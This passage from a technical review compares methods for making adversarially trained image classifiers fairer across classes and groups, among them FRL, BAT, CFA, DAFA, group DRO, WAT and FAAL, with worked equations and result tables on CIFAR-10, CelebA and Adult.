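| Clean error | 32.8% | 6.1% | 15.5% |
| Boundary error | 49.6% | 28.2% | 40.9% |
| Clean error relative to the limit | 12.3 points over | 14.4 points under | |
| Boundary error relative to the limit | 3.7 points over | 17.7 points under | |
| New clean multiplier | 0.0062 | 0 | |
| New boundary multiplier | 0.0019 | 0 | |

The clean multiplier for cats is 0.05 × 0.123. Because each class makes up only a tenth of the average error, this one update raises the weight of the cats' clean error by about 5.5%. The cats' clean error exceeds its limit by much more than their boundary error does, so most of the extra weight goes to classifying unmodified cats correctly.

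The radius is harder to work out because the printed formula, unlike the rule for the multipliers, does not subtract the average boundary error. As printed, it raises the radius from 8 to 8.18 for cats and to 8.09 for automobiles. It raises the radius for any class whose boundary error exceeds 5%, and every class here exceeds that. Subtracting the average would give a radius of 8.01 for cats and 7.93 for automobiles.

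If the errors stayed the same for 40 updates, the printed formula would give a radius of 16, the cap, for cats and 12.7 for automobiles, while the other reading would give 8.6 and 5.6. Xu and colleagues attribute Remargin's lower average boundary error to its larger radii, which fits the printed formula better.

### What FRL achieved

These results are for a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with a tolerance of 5 points, tested with PGD at radius 8. Xu and colleagues report error rates, converted here to accuracies.

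| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 80.4% | 60.9% | 50.7% | 22.4% |
| FRL, weights only | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| FRL, radii only | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| FRL, both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

Compared with PGD training, the full FRL method gains 13 points of worst-class robustness but loses 1.5 points of clean accuracy. Compared with TRADES at β = 6, it gains 8 points of worst-class robustness but loses 3.4 points of average robustness. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, FRL beats PGD training on every measure, raising worst-class robustness from 26.3% to 36.0%, average robustness from 53.6% to 56.1% and clean accuracy from 90.6% to 92.3%.

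Xu and colleagues conclude that weights alone cannot equalise robustness. The worst boundary error of any class fell only from 55.9% to 54.2%. Yet weights alone raised worst-class robust accuracy by 9.4 points, more than radii alone. The gain must have come largely from higher clean accuracy, because an image the network misclassifies without an attack cannot count as robust.

FRL also missed its targets on the test images. Across both datasets, both tolerances and all three versions, the largest boundary error of any class exceeded the average by more than the tolerance. The smallest gap was 8.8 points, for the full method on CIFAR-10 with a tolerance of 5. FRL narrows the gap, but the tolerance is a setting to tune and does not guarantee that the gap will stay within it.

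### Stopping the attack at the boundary

In *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022), Sun, Xu and colleagues objected that FRL helps weak classes by making strong ones worse. They noticed that PGD needs fewer steps to fool the network on some classes than on others. An attack with a fixed number of steps pushes images from the easily fooled classes far past the decision boundary, which makes them hard for the network to fit.

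Their method, BAT, ends the attack on each image as soon as the prediction changes, after at most ten steps. It keeps two points from the attack's path, the last one that the network still classified correctly (x⁻) and the first one that it misclassified (x⁺). The loss is

$$L(f(x^-),y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^+)\big) + \alpha\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,f(x^-)) + \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,f(x^+))\big]$$

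where U gives every class the same probability and α here sets the weight of the last term. BAT does not assign a radius to any class. Vulnerable classes simply receive smaller changes on average, because their images reach the boundary sooner. If the network already misclassifies an image before the attack, the published algorithm keeps the original for both points, so the β penalty is zero. Vulnerable classes contain more such images, which softens their training further.

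The last term addresses a different imbalance, in which attacked images collect in a few of the wrong classes. It is meant to remove this imbalance by pulling predictions near the boundary towards U.

Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it with 20-step PGD. Their errors are again converted to accuracies.

| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
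|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.2% | 63.7% | 52.6% | 26.2% |
| BAT without the last term | 85.0% | 71.2% | 52.1% | 26.1% |
| Full BAT | 87.1% | 74.1% | 55.5% | 29.7% |

Stopping the attack early raised worst-class clean accuracy by 7.5 points but did not improve worst-class robustness. The apparent gain in robustness came with the last term, and it disappeared under a stronger attack. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the original BAT code and attacked the resulting model with A³, a more reliable automated attack. Clean accuracy was still 87.2%, but robust accuracy was only 45.9% on average and 17.8% for the worst class. TRADES, trained on BAT's schedule, scored 49.5% and 20.9%.

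This is probably because the last term flattens the network's confidences. The sharpened attack of Tian and colleagues suggests that such a network can look more robust under plain PGD than it is. BAT's results are therefore better evidence that it recovers clean accuracy than that it protects weak classes.

FAIR-TAT (2025) also controls where attacks are aimed. It trains on targeted attacks, which push an image towards one chosen wrong class, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model predicts any wrong class. The choice of target determines which part of the decision boundary the training moves. For cats, an attack aimed at "dog" works on the border where most of the errors occur, while an attack aimed at "truck" works on a border that few cats are near. The developer can therefore choose which border to work on, which a class-wide radius does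 not allow because it applies in every direction at once.

### Smaller radii for weaker classes

In *CFA*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) first tested how each class responds to the settings of adversarial training. They trained eight networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD, using radii from 2 to 16 and the same radius for all classes in a network, and tested every network at radius 8. Around epochs 101 to 120, when overall robustness peaked, the easy classes kept improving as the training radius grew. Robustness fell for the hard classes, especially birds, cats and deer, once the radius went above 8.

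Near the end of training, at epochs 181 to 200, a larger radius helped every class. Wei and colleagues attributed this to robust overfitting, which a stronger attack reduces. They think FRL works the same way, with its larger radii limiting overfitting on the hard classes. They preferred to improve the network at its peak, where average robustness is higher.

The robustness weight β in TRADES showed a similar pattern. Raising it from 1 to 8 made easy classes more robust with little loss of clean accuracy, while hard classes lost a lot of clean accuracy for a small gain in robustness. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues later found that raising β from 3 to 9 for every class left the worst class's robust accuracy at about 21% and lowered the worst clean accuracy from 70.6% to 63.0%.

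CFA therefore sets the radius and robustness weight of class k from its current robust accuracy t_k, written as a fraction:

$$\varepsilon_k = (\lambda_1 + t_k)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \beta_k = (\lambda_2 + t_k)\,\beta$$

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ keep the settings of a very weak class from shrinking toward zero. Wei and colleagues use λ₁ = 0.5 in an example run published with their code. With that value, a class with 17% robust accuracy, such as the cats of Xu and colleagues, would train at a radius of (0.5 + 0.17) × 8, or about 5.4. Automobiles, at 67%, would train at about 9.4. The weaker class therefore gets the smaller radius, which is the opposite of the approach in FRL and FARMUR.

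Another component of CFA, unrelated to the attack, averages the weights of networks from different epochs to steady the result. It leaves out epochs in which the worst class's robustness on held-out images falls below a threshold. Without averaging, worst-class robustness can change by nearly 10 points between neighbouring epochs, while overall robustness changes by less than one. In one run of ordinary PGD training, worst-class robustness rose from 23.5% at epoch 108 to 28.1% two epochs later, while overall robustness fell from 53.2% to 52.6%.

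These swings could distort any comparison in this section, because choosing between two nearby epochs can change worst-class robustness by as much as the gains reported for many of the methods.

Lee and colleagues took CFA apart on CIFAR-10, using its own training schedule, an 18-layer ResNet and the A³ attack:

| Training | Clean, average | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
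| TRADES | 84.1% | 48.9% | 20.4% |
| With plain weight averaging | 84.0% | 50.6% | 22.2% |
| With class-specific radius and β | 81.7% | 49.8% | 22.6% |
| With class-specific settings and plain averaging | 81.7% | 51.0% | 23.2% |
| Full CFA, with selective averaging | 79.8% | 50.8% | 27.6% |

The full CFA method raises robust accuracy by 7.2 points on the worst class and almost 2 points on average, but lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points. The class-specific radius and β account for only 2.2 of the 7.2 points, and both figures have a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Most of the improvement appears when selective averaging is added. CFA's success is therefore weak evidence on whether training should use weaker attacks for weak classes.

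### Taking robustness from similar classes

Lee and colleagues argue that FRL and similar earlier methods hold back the wrong classes. These methods choose the easiest classes, such as automobiles and ships, although attacks rarely turn a cat into a vehicle. To show how much a class's robustness depends on the other classes, they trained one robust network on cats and four other animals and another on the same cat images and four kinds of vehicle. Cats were the least robust class in the first network and the most robust in the second.

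An experiment by Sun and colleagues also supports the argument. They deleted four easy classes (automobile, frog, ship and truck) from CIFAR-10 and trained on the other six with PGD. The worst class's robust accuracy rose from 18.8% to 19.5%. When they deleted birds, cats, deer and dogs instead, the worst remaining class reached 50.7%.

FARMUR is meant to help vulnerable classes partly by relaxing the robust ones, so it is discouraging that removing four robust classes altogether hardly helped. The result is not conclusive, because removing those classes also removed training data from which the network could learn robust features.

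DAFA, the method of Lee and colleagues, moves weight between pairs of classes according to their similarity. Let p_i(j) be the average probability that the network gives to class j when it sees attacked images of class i. A high p_i(i) means that class i is easy, and a high p_i(j) means that i looks like j. For each pair, DAFA takes weight from the easier class and gives it to the harder one. If i is the harder class, the amount is

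$$\lambda\, p_i(j)\, p_j(j)$$

where λ scales all the transfers. Every class starts with a weight W of 1, and the total never changes. The weight then enters the TRADES loss in two places:

$$W_y\,L(f(x),y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le W_y\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

As an example with λ = 1, take only the transfers among three of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 for cats, 0.5 for dogs and 0.8 for cars. It gives "dog" a probability of 0.25 for cats, and it gives "car" 0.02 for both animals. Dogs hand cats 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Cars hand cats 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 and dogs the same. Before any transfers with the other seven classes, the weights and radii are:

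| Class | Weight W | Training radius |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.141 | 9.1 |
| Dog | 0.891 | 7.1 |
| Car | 0.968 | 7.7 |

Dogs have the smallest radius of the three, although they are much less robust than cars. FARMUR would instead relax the training for cars and leave it unchanged for dogs.

The measurement adds almost no computation, because the probabilities come from attacks that training has to run anyway. DAFA computes the weights once, after 70 of 110 epochs. When Lee and colleagues computed them after only ten epochs, worst-class robustness was 29.6% instead of 30.5%, so the probabilities are already useful early in training. FARMUR's DeepFool measurement on UTKFace is slow by comparison, taking six hours, but class probabilities would not show which races resemble each other when the network predicts age.

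Lee and colleagues tested DAFA with a ResNet-18 and A³ on three datasets, with three runs each:

| Dataset and training | Clean, average | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 82.0% | 49.8% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, DAFA | 81.6% | 49.1% | 30.5% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 58.3% | 25.6% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DAFA | 58.1% | 25.1% | 2.3% |
| STL-10, TRADES | 61.1% | 31.4% | 7.7% |
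| STL-10, DAFA | 60.5% | 30.0% | 10.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the worst class gains nine points and the averages fall by less than one. The gain on CIFAR-100 is much weaker evidence because each class has 100 test images, which makes one percentage point a single image.

The size of the weight transfers affects both worst-class and average robustness. With λ = 1.5, robustness on CIFAR-10's worst class reached 32.0%, but average robustness slipped to 48.4%. With λ = 2, worst-class robustness fell back to 29.3%, probably because a class that had lost too much weight became the weakest.

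### The dispute over direction

The table sets out how each method treats a vulnerable class compared with the others.

| Method | Attack radius | Robustness weight β | Loss weight | Authors' reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARMUR | full; robust groups get no attack | full; robust groups get zero | larger if vulnerable images are in the minority | robust groups can spare some robustness |
| FRL | larger, up to 16 | larger if boundary error is over the limit | larger on clean error over the limit | weights alone do not lower the boundary error enough |
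| BAT | same limit, but the attack stops sooner | same | same | images far past the boundary are too hard to fit |
| CFA | smaller | smaller | no separate weight | strong attacks cost hard classes more than they gain |
| DAFA | larger than for similar, easier classes | same | larger on the clean loss | the boundary with similar classes has to move |

Wei and colleagues support CFA by analyzing a simplified two-class problem. Each input has one strong feature that an attacker cannot change, but it indicates the correct class less reliably for the hard class than for the easy one. Many other features are weakly informative and easy to change. As the attack radius grows, the best classifier relies more on the strong feature, which suits the easy class. They prove that the hard class then loses more clean accuracy and gains less robustness than the easy class. Because the hard class still gains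 some robustness, the proof supports giving it a smaller radius to preserve clean accuracy, but not to improve robustness.

Lee and colleagues use a different simplified problem, and it reveals why the two camps can both be right. Imagine cats spread around the point 2 on a line and dogs spread equally widely around −2. A training attack shifts each class towards the other by its radius, so the network sees cats around 2 − ε_cat and dogs around −2 + ε_dog. The best boundary lies halfway between them:

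$$b = \frac{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{dog}} - \varepsilon_{\mathrm{cat}}}{2}$$

If both radii are 1, the boundary is at 0. If both rise to 1.5, it stays there. If cats train at 1.5 and dogs at 0.5, it moves to −0.5, which leaves the centre of the cats 2.5 away and the centre of the dogs 1.5 away. In this problem, only the difference between the radii matters. (The wording of the corresponding theorem in the DAFA paper states the reverse, but its inequalities and proof agree with this calculation.)

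Wei and colleagues changed the radius for all classes together, in their proof and in their eight networks. The network trained with a radius of 12 did badly on cats, but it used that radius for dogs too. This result does not show how well a network would do on cats if their radius were 12 and the radius for dogs stayed at 8, which is what matters for a method with class-specific radii.

### Experiments that isolate the direction

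Some experiments change only the attack on particular classes. Others change several settings at once, or change one setting for every class.

| Experiment | What changed | Effect on the vulnerable class |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, deer | radius of one class, up to 2.5 times the original | boundary error fell and clean error did not rise |
| Lee and colleagues, birds against cats | the two radii relative to each other | the class with the larger radius did better, with and without an attack |
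| Lee and colleagues, TRADES | DAFA's radii without its loss weights | worst class rose from 21.3% to 23.6% |
| Lee and colleagues, PGD training | DAFA's radii without its loss weights | worst class fell from 18.3% to 15.2% |
| Sun and colleagues | attack stopped at the boundary | worst class unchanged, at about 26% |
| Wei and colleagues | one radius for all classes | birds, cats and deer fell above 8 at the peak of training |
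| Lee and colleagues, CFA | class-specific radius and β together | worst class rose from 20.4% to 22.6% |

With TRADES, the evidence favours a larger radius for the vulnerable class, but the effect is small. DAFA's radii alone added 2.3 points, which is not far outside the margins of error of 1.2 and 0.9 points. Larger radii for the weakest class brought no gain in the independent reimplementation of FRL.

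The same choice did harm under PGD training. The worst class lost the three points of robustness and almost ten points of clean accuracy, which fell from 64.6% to 54.9%. Lee and colleagues suggest that this happened because PGD training has no clean loss. The network never trains on an unmodified image, so when cats train at a large radius, it can assign the region around the real cats to a third class. This cannot happen with only two classes, and there a larger radius helped even under PGD training. When they trained on random points between each original image and its attacked version, the larger radius raised worst-class robustness by about two points. FARMUR keeps the clean loss for every group, so this problem should not affect it.

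The radius matters less than the balance between the clean loss and the penalty. On CIFAR-10, DAFA's heavier clean loss for hard classes raised worst-class robustness from 21.3% to 28.1% by itself, about three times the gain from adjusting the radii. Lee and colleagues left the penalty unweighted because a larger β for the worst class had reduced clean accuracy without making that class more robust. A class with W = 1.14 and β = 6 therefore trains with an effective ratio of penalty to clean loss of 5.3. DAFA and CFA both reduce the penalty on hard classes relative to the clean loss, although they move the radius in opposite directions.

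Xu and colleagues raised the weight of the boundary error for the deer class alone, up to 4.5 times that of other classes. The class's boundary error fell, but its clean error rose.

FARMUR sets the radius in the direction that the TRADES experiments favour. It sets β in the opposite direction from CFA and DAFA, applying the full penalty to the groups that seem to gain least from it. A variant could keep FARMUR's split but also give more weight to the clean loss of the vulnerable groups. This would test whether the weakest classes need more attack training or more help with unmodified images.

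## Training for the worst-off group or under a fairness limit

FARMUR, FRL, CFA and DAFA all use a rule, fixed in advance, to turn a group's measured weakness into a label, a loss weight or an attack radius. Another approach is to write the goal into the objective, so that the optimisation determines each group's weight. The goal can be to minimise the largest group loss or to keep the gap between two groups below a limit.

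### Minimising the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) prepares a model for test data that mixes the groups in unknown proportions. If L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g and q_g is that group's share of the test data, the loss on the mixture is the sum of q_g L_g(θ). Group DRO minimises this loss for the worst possible mixture:

$$\min_\theta \max_{q}\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g L_g(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta)$$

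The weights q_g are nonnegative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term, and it equals that term when the worst group has all the weight.

Giving the worst group all the weight at every step would make training jump from group to group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, saw instability in an earlier algorithm that picked out the worst group each time. Their own algorithm moves the weights gradually. The new weights q′ should favour high-loss groups but stay close to the old weights q, a compromise that can be written as

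$$q' = \arg\max_{p}\Big[\sum_g p_g L_g - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big]$$

where η sets how far the weights may move. Setting the derivative with respect to each p_g to zero, while keeping the total at 1, gives the multiplicative weight update:

$$q'_g = \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Here is one update for three hypothetical groups with η = 0.5:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
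|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Old weight | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Multiplier | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| New weight | 22.7% | 29.2% | 48.1% |

The network then takes an ordinary training step on the weighted loss, and the cycle repeats. The published algorithm instead draws one group at random per step and updates only that group's weight before rescaling, which has a similar effect over many steps. With η = 0.01, it would take 50 updates with the same losses to produce the weights in the last row.

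The extra arithmetic adds less than 5% to training time. Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges when the loss is convex, which means it has a single valley. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the guarantee does not cover the networks discussed here.

### Why the training loss can mislead

Group DRO can fail when a network is large enough to memorise its training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. With standard settings, the network trained ordinarily and the one trained with group DRO both classified nearly every training image in every group correctly. All the group losses were close to zero, so reweighting the groups had little effect, and both networks were only 41.1% accurate on their worst group in the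 test set.

A much stronger penalty on large network weights stopped the memorising. Group DRO then reached 86.7% worst-group accuracy and 93.5% average accuracy, compared with 37.8% and 95.8% for ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues say that group DRO gives no improvement without such a penalty, but their table shows a gain of 17 points without it on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures placed on land or water backgrounds.

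Small groups are the easiest to memorise. In one network trained on Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group (56 training images), but 1.0 point lower for the largest. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to tune, gives small groups more weight. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

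These tests used unmodified inputs, but robust overfitting creates the same problem in adversarial training.

Sagawa and colleagues also ask whether fixed weights could replace group DRO. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always reproduces the group DRO solution, but for non-convex losses such a set may not exist. In their two-point example, group DRO reduces the larger loss to 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0. On a language task, fixed weights set to the inverse of group size gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

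### Adding adversarial attacks

Chiu and Ma (2022), in *Learning Representations Robust to Group Shifts and Adversarial Examples*, put an attack inside the group loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim g}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

At each step, the program draws a batch from one group, attacks it with PGD, and uses the loss on the attacked images both to update the group's weight and to train the network. It also multiplies each attack step by the group's weight, so a group with a high loss gets a stronger attack. FRL and DAFA also strengthen the attack on vulnerable groups.

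If Chiu and Ma's code follows their published algorithm, the scaling makes most classes train against much weaker attacks than the stated radius suggests, a side effect they do not discuss. Their attack takes five steps of 0.01, before scaling, on pixel values from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, each class starts with a weight of 0.1, so five scaled steps move a pixel by at most 0.005, or about 1.3 on the 0–255 scale. The stated radius is 8 on that scale, and a class would need 63% of the total weight to reach it.

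The table gives worst-group accuracy under attack.

| Dataset and radius | Adversarial training | With group DRO | With group DRO and scaled attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, radius 8 | 51.4% | 59.8% | 61.3% |
| CelebA, radius 2 | 37.7% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Waterbirds, radius 2 | 55.5% | 60.8% | 64.5% |

Most of the gain comes from the group weights, and scaling the attack adds 0.5 to 3.7 points. With both changes, average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 79.2% to 77.7%.

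These percentages are useful only for comparisons within the study. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 22.3% accuracy under this attack, which suggests, as in the study by Ye and colleagues, that the attack was weak. The Waterbirds figures are also inconsistent. The adversarially trained network has an average accuracy of 38.3% under attack, but 55.5% on its worst group. Accuracy on the worst group cannot exceed the average across all groups, so the two numbers must come from different networks, attacks or images. The CelebA result is the most relevant to demographic groups, because its four groups combine sex with hair colour, but it needs to be confirmed with a stronger attack.

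### Worst-class adversarial training

Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, apply the same idea to TRADES. Worst-class adversarial training (WAT) measures each class's TRADES loss on held-out validation images after every epoch, which avoids the problem of memorised training data. The weight of class k in epoch t depends on the sum of its past validation losses:

$$w_k^t = \frac{\exp\big(\eta\sum_{i<t} L_k^{\mathrm{val}}(f^i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}\exp\big(\eta\sum_{i<t} L_j^{\mathrm{val}}(f^i)\big)}$$

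This is the multiplicative update written out over all previous epochs. The index 0 stands for the average loss over all K classes, which Li and Liu treat as one more group. Including it does not change the goal, since the average can never exceed the largest class loss, but it makes the weights more even during training because some weight is always shared equally among the classes.

Before introducing the method, Li and Liu show that choosing a weight by hand is hard. When they raised the weight of the weakest CIFAR-10 class in TRADES from 0.05 to 0.15 (equal weighting would be 0.1), that class's robust accuracy rose by 23.1 points and average robust accuracy fell by only 0.09 points. Raising the weight further, to 0.25, lowered both worst-class and average robustness.

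They compared WAT with other methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and AutoAttack. "Cost-sensitive" is the fixed weighting of Benz and colleagues.

| Training | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.1% | 64.6% | 48.6% | 21.7% |
| FRL, weights and radii | 80.7% | 71.4% | 45.9% | 26.1% |
| Cost-sensitive | 76.3% | 67.1% | 40.3% | 29.2% |
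| WAT | 81.0% | 69.5% | 46.0% | 30.1% |

Compared with TRADES, WAT raises worst-class robustness by 8.4 points and lowers average robustness by 2.6 points. On a larger network, the gain was 9.8 points and the loss was 2.1. WAT is only slightly better than cost-sensitive weighting on the worst class, but cost-sensitive weighting loses over eight points of average robustness.

The comparison also shows why variance is a weak measure of fairness. Under a different attack, cost-sensitive weighting had the lowest variance between classes (0.0027, against 0.0147 for WAT and 0.0269 for TRADES), but WAT was more robust both on average and for the worst class. Li and Liu prefer a score that subtracts the relative loss in average robustness from the relative gain in worst-class robustness. For WAT it is 39% minus 5%, or 0.33. However, a relative gain can exaggerate small changes. On CIFAR-100, correctly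 classifying one more image in the worst class can raise its robustness from 1% to 2%, which adds 1.0 to the score.

The step size η controls how strongly WAT favours weak classes. Raising η from 0.01 to 0.5 increased worst-class robustness from 22.6% to 31.1% but reduced average robustness from 47.7% to 44.0%. Each setting requires a separate training run, which *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) identifies as a drawback of group DRO in general. This drawback is greater in adversarial training because every run is slow.

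### Reweighting an existing robust model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning*, wanted to repair a robust network without training it again from the beginning. (They are not the team behind TRADES.) Their method, FAAL, adds a step between the attack and the weight update. After attacking a batch, it finds the class weights that make the loss on that batch as large as possible, within a limit:

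$$\max_{q}\sum_{c=1}^{C} q_c\,\ell'_c \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,q)\le\tau$$

U gives every class the same weight, and τ limits how far q may move from it. At τ = 0, the method is ordinary adversarial training. Without a limit, the worst class would get all the weight. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, uses τ = 0.5, so a single class can get up to about 57% of the weight if the other nine share the rest equally.

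The loss ℓ′ that determines the weights is the probability the network gives to the most probable wrong class minus the probability it gives to the correct one, averaged over the images in the class. This difference always lies between −1 and 1, so a few badly misclassified images cannot dominate a class's average. The network trains on the usual classification loss, multiplied by the class weights. FAAL needs no validation set, but each weight depends on few images. A batch of 128 has about 13 images per class on CIFAR-10 and one or two on CIFAR-100, where some classes will be missing.

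A theorem in the paper is meant to guarantee that the reweighted loss is an upper bound on the loss after an unknown shift between classes. As printed, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−τn+O(n)) for n samples. The O(n) term can grow as fast as τn, so this expression need not approach 1 as the data grows. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

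Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a wide CIFAR-10 network already trained with PGD and tested it with AutoAttack at radius 8. AWP is an add-on that also perturbs the network's weights during training.

| Fine-tuning | Epochs | Clean, average | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.1% | 52.5% | 24.4% |
| FRL | 80 | 83.3% | 47.0% | 33.1% |
| FAAL | 2 | 86.2% | 50.8% | 35.7% |
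| FAAL with AWP | 2 | 85.5% | 52.5% | 36.9% |

Two epochs of FAAL raised worst-class robustness by 11.3 points and lowered average robustness by 1.7 points. With AWP, worst-class robustness rose by 12.5 points and average robustness did not fall. When the starting network came from TRADES, FAAL and FRL reached almost the same worst-class robustness (35.3% and 35.4%), so FAAL's clearest advantage is speed. The comparison lacks a control with two epochs of PGD training and equal class weights, which would show how much of the gain comes from the new weights.

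FAAL also works when training starts from scratch. These results are for a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, again under AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean, average | Robust, average | Robust, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.5% | 49.1% | 20.7% |
| CFA with TRADES | 80.4% | 50.1% | 26.5% |
| WAT | 80.4% | 46.2% | 30.7% |
| FAAL with TRADES | 81.6% | 48.5% | 33.6% |

The WAT figures are close to those Li and Liu reported for a similar network, which independently supports them. FAAL's figures include weight averaging from epoch 100. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, plain averaging raised a TRADES network's worst-class accuracy by only about two points, so averaging probably explains little of FAAL's 12.9-point gain. On CIFAR-100, FAAL raised worst-class accuracy only from 1% to 2% or 3%.

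Computing adaptive weights takes little time compared with generating the attacks. On one graphics card, a CIFAR-10 epoch took 2.63 minutes with TRADES, 2.69 with FAAL and 2.88 with WAT. A later method, class-optimal distribution training (CODA, 2025), also includes the class weights in the optimisation.

### When a group changes rank

A group that was robust at the start of retraining can become the weakest before the end. FARMUR splits the groups only once, so it cannot adjust for this, and the groups it has stopped attacking are the most likely to lose robustness.

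Group DRO and WAT do respond, but with a delay. Suppose that after one update in the first example, group A's loss rises to 1.5, group C's falls to 0.9, and group B's stays at 1.0. All three losses then remain constant.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1 (old losses) | 22.7% | 29.2% | 48.1% |
| After update 2 | 28.0% | 28.0% | 44.0% |
| After update 3 | 34.0% | 26.5% | 39.5% |
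| After update 4 | 40.5% | 24.6% | 34.9% |

Group A becomes the worst group before update 2 but does not get the largest weight until update 4, because the weights reflect all past losses. WAT updates its weights once per epoch, so a similar delay would last several epochs, a large share of a 20-epoch retraining like FARMUR's. FAAL starts again from equal weights in every batch, so it would favour group A immediately, but it would also react to chance differences between batches.

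FARMUR could relabel its groups every few epochs, but relabelling with DeepFool would be slow. Accuracy under the training attack would be faster to measure, but FARMUR does not attack its robust groups, so it would have to run extra attacks to monitor them. Frequent relabelling could also cause attacks on a class near the average, such as frogs, to start and stop repeatedly. WAT and FAAL avoid both problems because they attack every class throughout training and change only its weight.

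### A cap on the gap between men and women

Training can minimise the average loss while limiting a difference between groups, instead of minimising the largest loss. FRL's tolerances limit differences in error between classes. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank) limits a difference in predictions between the sexes.

They use the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark with 45,222 complete records, in which a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model does not see the person's sex, but the training program does. It requires

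$$\big(\bar p_{\mathrm{men}} - \bar p_{\mathrm{women}}\big)^2 \le c$$

where p̄ is the average predicted probability of a high income, computed on attacked records. The middle of their five caps, c = 0.015, allows a gap of √0.015, or 12.2 percentage points.

With g for the amount by which the squared gap exceeds c, the training loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} + \lambda g + \frac{\mu}{2}\max(g,0)^2$$

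L_adv is the usual loss on attacked records. After every epoch, the program adds g to the multiplier λ, without letting it fall below zero, and doubles μ if the excess has not shrunk to a quarter of its previous size. Suppose the gap stayed at 18 points, so that g = 0.0174. After ten epochs λ would be only 0.17, but μ would have grown from 1 to 512, and the last term would push the gap down about fifty times as hard as the λ term. So when the gap stays above the cap, most of the pressure to reduce it comes from doubling μ.

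They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, each with three random seeds, and attacked them at a radius of 0.3 in standardised units. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else. Both gaps are the men's rate minus the women's, in percentage points.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy under attack | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in true-positive rates |
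|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 64.1% | 23.9 | 14.0 |
| Logistic, PGD | 71.9% | 19.2 | 16.1 |
| Logistic, PGD with cap | 67.3% | 9.2 | −2.7 |
| Network, ordinary | 62.8% | 24.2 | 6.4 |
| Network, PGD | 74.2% | 18.9 | 9.9 |
| Network, PGD with cap | 71.1% | 9.6 | −9.8 |

The cap about halves the gap in positive predictions but lowers balanced accuracy by 4.6 points for the logistic regression and 3.1 for the network. Both remain more accurate under attack than the ordinary models. The logistic regression loses this advantage at the tightest cap, c = 0.005, which almost eliminates its gap in positive predictions but leaves it only 59.0% accurate, five points worse than with ordinary training.

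### Why the true-positive gap reverses

The true-positive rate is the share of actual high earners whom the model recognises. It is higher for men with PGD training and higher for women with the cap, because the shares of men and women who are high earners differ in this dataset. Those shares are about 31% for men and 11% for women, as inferred from the published rates.

Suppose a model recognised half of the high earners of each sex and made no other positive predictions. It would give a positive prediction to 15.7% of men and 5.7% of women, a gap of 10 points, even though it treated high earners of both sexes equally. To narrow that gap, the model must recognise a smaller share of high-earning men than women, or wrongly label more women as high earners. The logistic regression behaves similarly. On unmodified records, its true-positive gap changes sign as the gap in positive predictions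 narrows from 12 to 9 points.

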